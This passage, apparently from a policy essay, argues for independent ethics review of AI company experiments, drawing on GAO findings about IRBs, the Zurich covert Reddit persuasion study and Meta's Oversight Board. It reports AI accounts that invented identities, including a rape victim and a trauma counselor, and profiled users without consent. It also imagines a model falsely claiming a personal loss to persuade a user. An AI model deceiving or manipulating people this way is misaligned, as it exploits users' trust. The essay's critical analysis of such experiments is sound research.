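The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that HHS oversees about 2,300 IRBs in the United States and inspects few of them. One HHS agency aims for three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate, visiting every board would take more than 500 years. GAO also concluded, as the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem* notes, that OHRP and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not assessed whether IRBs are effective.

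The senators were especially worried about commercial boards, which charge for reviewing other organizations' studies. GAO examined how two large for-profit boards had consolidated the business, according to JD Supra. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2023) said that private equity ownership had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. These concerns matter for AI companies because they have no university board to turn to. OpenAI's trial with MIT, for instance, went to a commercial board. A conflict of interest is a reason to suspect bad decisions, but showing that commercial boards protect people less well would require a way to measure protection.

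GAO recommended that HHS look for one, and in October 2024 the two agencies held a webinar on the subject. The summary, OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), records an FDA official's statement that no validated performance measures exist. The speakers considered these substitutes:

- **Checking studies after approval.** Audits can show whether researchers follow the approved plan, but the plan itself may have been a bad one.
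- **Accreditation and peer review.** In a survey of administrators at accredited programs, 73% of the 103 who replied thought accreditation had strengthened the protection of participants. They were judging a system they had chosen to join.
- **Asking participants.** Luke Gelinas, who chairs an IRB at the commercial provider Advarra, pointed out that people can come to harm after an excellent review and escape harm after a careless one.
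- **Judging the board's deliberations.** Reviewers can observe whether a board discusses the right questions, though a good discussion doesn't guarantee a safe study.

Some researchers also complain that boards disagree with one another. The political scientists Gadarian and Albertson (2014), in *Was the Facebook emotion experiment unethical?*, write that some proposals are approved quickly at one institution and take months at another. This is testimony from two experienced researchers, so we can't tell from it how often this happens or which board was right. It would help to give several boards the same made-up proposal and compare their decisions, which is one approach GAO suggested.

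Gadarian and Albertson argue that IRBs protect institutions from legal liability rather than guard ethics. This is plausible, since universities have good reason to fear lawsuits, but that fear can also make a board insist on proper consent. At a company, the same fear could work against users, because the company's lawyers might prefer that nobody write down risks in a record that could become evidence in court.

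An AI company's critics can't point to a measured reduction in harm from IRB review, but the company can't point to evidence that review achieves nothing.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change the opinions of people who did not know they were talking to it. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly 4 million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to replies they find persuasive.

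The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how software randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas imitated the forum's style. For each post, the software generated 16 replies, an AI judge picked the best one, and a semi-automated account posted it, usually within half an hour.

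The personalized replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17%, and those in the forum's style 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters. The comparison is less reliable than it looks because the researchers discarded posts that had since disappeared, keeping only 478 of 1,061. A delta also shows that someone acknowledged a good argument, but we don't know whether the person still held the new view a week later.

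Many of the replies included lies about who was writing. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed some identity or personal experience, ranging from fairly harmless claims, such as working in technology, to invented trauma. A researcher had read every comment before it was posted to make sure it was not harmful.

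In the profiling instructions, the researchers also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

### What the committee had been told

In April 2024, the Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the researchers' project on using AI to reduce polarization in political discussions about values. The project consisted of four studies, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that one involved AI agents in online forums.

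The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) quotes the university's explanation that such recommendations are not legally binding. The researchers informed nobody until they had finished and broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI.

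In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) write that the committee had authorized arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalized ones without consulting it again. The researchers cited a provision for group applications, which lets a team apply before it has settled the details of each study. With so few posts, the difference between 18% and 17% could easily be chance, so the researchers profiled people without permission for no measurable gain.

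Under the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), the ethics committee gives positive, negative or conditionally positive opinions. Researchers "should" apply again if a change means they can no longer clearly answer "no" to a question on an ethics checklist. In a secret experiment, the team has already answered "yes" to the questions about consent and deception, so it could make the experiment considerably more intrusive without changing any answer or being expected to reapply.

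The researchers could still use the review as a credential. They gave the moderators an approval number when they disclosed the experiment, and they wrote in their draft that the ethics committee had approved it.

### How the university responded

The researchers wrote to the moderators in March 2025. The moderators filed a complaint with the university, and on April 26 they told the forum. By then the committee's chair had replied that the university had investigated carefully and issued the principal investigator a formal warning. The university could not forbid publication, and it advised against suppressing the paper. It considered the project's insights important and the risks, including trauma, minimal.

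Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts used in it and announced legal demands. Within days, the researchers decided not to publish, and they later apologized. Their university announced a further investigation and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before experiments.

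The university also disputed that the experiment was its own. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, it said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and begun the study afterwards, so the researchers were responsible. Zurich's data protection commissioner did not know whether to investigate the university or individuals. Cornell had also said that its researchers were not "engaged" in Facebook's emotion experiment. In both cases, a university was connected to the study, but nobody with the power to stop it had accepted responsibility for it.

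The committee's later documents show only part of the promised change. The University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026) asks whether a study might conflict with an online platform's norms and tells researchers to justify any departure from them. But answering "yes" still makes an application only "recommended". The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025) still allows group applications lasting up to four years and leaves researchers to judge whether a change needs further review.

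### Would a binding decision have helped?

Outside review would probably protect users if the committee could enforce its own advice. The moderators say they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked, so the experiment could not have gone ahead on that forum if the committee had been able to require compliance with the platform's rules.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says she would have asked whether the risk was low, whether another method could answer the question, and whether the knowledge justified going without consent. She would also have required a debriefing that let people withdraw their data, and permission from the moderators. There was arguably another method, since the moderators point out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum,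 with no live users. The researchers answered that paid volunteers and artificial settings don't show how people behave in ordinary life.

Hurst admits that she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist. Advance review of language models has this limit because reviewers cannot read the replies before the model generates them. A board would therefore need to see samples while a study was running and be able to stop it.

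Official action over an experiment also depends on someone noticing it. The researchers report that no forum user suspected the experiment's comments of being AI-generated, and Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* asks whether there would have been any official action without the volunteer moderators' investigation. Chatbot users have no such moderators, and the company that runs the test also runs the platform.

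### What Meta's Oversight Board adds

The Zurich committee's members did not depend on the research team for their jobs, but the committee could not block a study. Facebook's internal group had that power but consisted of employees. The Oversight Board is the best test of whether a company will accept a body that has both independence and power.

The board has become more independent over time. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an essay by a founding member, says that Meta chose many of the first members, including the author, but that the board now recruits its own. Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the board. The author considers this a weakness and would prefer a fund supported by the whole industry, but does not believe it has compromised the board's decisions.

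Meta has accepted the board's binding rulings. For example, it restored an anti-scam video from the Taiwanese authorities after the board overturned its removal. Meta can reject the board's broader recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos's adoption rate includes recommendations adopted only in part, so a company could score high by adopting just the easy parts of most of them. The board does publish an assessment of how Meta responds, which is more than the public gets from any of the companies' research reviewers.

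The larger limitation is that the board's binding power covers only individual posts. The founding member publicly denounced Meta's retreat from content moderation, which is a good sign of independence, but the board can't overrule policy changes like this one. An equivalent board at an AI company could rule on one conversation but only comment on the model that produced it. Both accounts come from board members, so neither is neutral.

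Meta's Oversight Board shows that a company can fund a body that overrules it and stay in business. But Meta has accepted correction only on individual posts, after the fact. Letting outsiders delay a product change would burden a company much more, and the board's record doesn't show whether any company would accept that.

### The cost of delay

The Zurich committee meets about every two months and can take up to two months to give an opinion. A chatbot company may change its model several times in that period. A board working at an academic pace would delay nearly everything, including changes that protect people.

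Whether review is worth the delay depends partly on how long a harmful update would otherwise stay in use. Suppose that an update is either harmful or beneficial, that the weekly harm of a bad one equals the weekly benefit of a good one, and that reviewers can always tell them apart. If the company would take *d* weeks to withdraw a bad update without review, and review would delay a good one by *w* weeks, then review does more good than harm when the chance that the update is bad is greater than *w* ÷ (*w* + *d*).

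| Review takes | A bad update would stay in use for | Review is worthwhile if the chance of a bad update exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 1 week | 89% |
| 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 50% |
| 2 days | 1 week | 22% |
| 2 days | 8 weeks | 3% |

Reviewers' mistakes raise these thresholds, and harms far larger than any likely benefit lower them. Still, an eight-week review of every update would be hard to defend, while a two-day review makes sense even when few updates are bad, as long as the bad ones are hard to spot. OpenAI withdrew HH within days because its flattery was so obvious, but a subtler shift in a model's values could last for months.

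Speeding up the board may not be enough to shorten the review. At the 2024 webinar, an administrator from Penn State said her staff had cut their own turnaround time but then found that researchers were taking longer with their part. A company would also need clear forms and people who know how to fill them in.

### The other costs, and the replies

If a company needs approval to run an A/B test but not to release a change, it has an incentive to skip the test. Such a rule would make policy out of what Meyer calls the A/B illusion, the tendency to judge a test more harshly than an untested release of the same change. Requiring review of the change whether or not the company tests it would remove the incentive.

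**Many cases would be trivial.** American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC*, which criticizes the bill's breadth, notes that Google ran 7,000 A/B tests in 2011. No committee could discuss 19 tests a day. But if quick screening sent 2% of them to the full board, it would have 140 cases a year, or nearly three a week, which a paid board could manage.

Companies might publish less if publishing brought scrutiny, as it did for Facebook. The moderators of r/changemyview wanted the results of the University of Zurich experiment kept unpublished to deter similar experiments, while the university thought the findings too important to suppress. Both had a point, but the outcome was unsatisfactory because the draft circulated anyway, without the full paper that would have let other researchers check it. Requiring review whether or not a company plans to publish would at least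 remove the incentive to withhold results.

American Action Forum also warns that if platforms had to disclose every small change to an algorithm, scammers could use the notices to get around spam filters. This is a good reason to delay publishing the details, but a weak reason to withhold them from reviewers. Zurich's committee members have a duty of secrecy, and its outside experts must sign a confidentiality declaration. An AI company's board could work the same way and publish a general summary once a test was over.

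### Fast screening, with full review for the few

Most of these replies depend on sorting proposals quickly. Zurich's rules could serve as a model. The committee can decide on urgent or low-risk studies by correspondence, but the members taking part must be unanimous and any member can insist on a meeting, so one doubtful reviewer can slow a proposal down.

For a chatbot company, a screener could clear changes to layout, speed or formatting within a day or two. The full board would review tests that change how the model handles moral disagreement, emotional attachment or users in distress, and any test that profiles people or hides something they would want to know. The company could make urgent fixes immediately and have them reviewed afterwards, as the Common Rule allows when researchers must remove an immediate hazard.

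The weak point of screening is the person who decides which tests go to the board. The University of Zurich let its researchers decide whether changes to their own study needed further review. A screener from outside the product team would be better, and the board should also check a random sample of the tests the screener cleared, to find any that should have been reviewed.

### Who could enforce a refusal?

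Reddit could ban the Zurich accounts because it controlled the site. A journal can refuse a paper, and a university can discipline its staff while they work there. None of these powers would stop a company from changing its own chatbot.

A company could bind itself by contract to obey its review board, though somebody would need both the right to sue and a reason to do so. It could also promise publicly to obey the board. If it then broke the promise in secret, the FTC could treat this as deception. But the company could easily withdraw the promise.

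Only a law would stop a company from running an experiment its board had rejected. The DETOUR bill would have let the FTC seek fines from a company that did so. American Action Forum argues that the bill's vague language would have let the agency second-guess almost any design decision, which is a fair criticism of the first version. A narrower law could leave the ethical judgment to the board and have the regulator check only whether a test had approval.

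Even that check requires evidence, and the simplest source would be the software that assigns users to arms. A company could set it to block any listed type of test the board has not authorized, and to keep a log for an outside auditor. Engineers could still mislabel a test or get around the lock, but they would have to do so deliberately and would leave traces. OHRP could not do the auditing, because its staff has been reduced and it conducts few investigations.

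### The example test before an outside board

A screener would send the example test to the full board because it changes how the model argues about ethics. The plan would probably not meet the conditions for waiving consent, which overlap with Hurst's questions.

The board would probably refuse the plan as it stands and invite a smaller one. It should also ask to read a sample of replies, with users' details removed, in the first days of any live test, because reviewers can't see from the proposal everything the model might say. The company may have trained the new version only to be more candid, but the model might still try to persuade the woman by falsely claiming that it, too, once refused to visit a dying parent. Someone would need the authority to switch the version off the same day such a reply was found.
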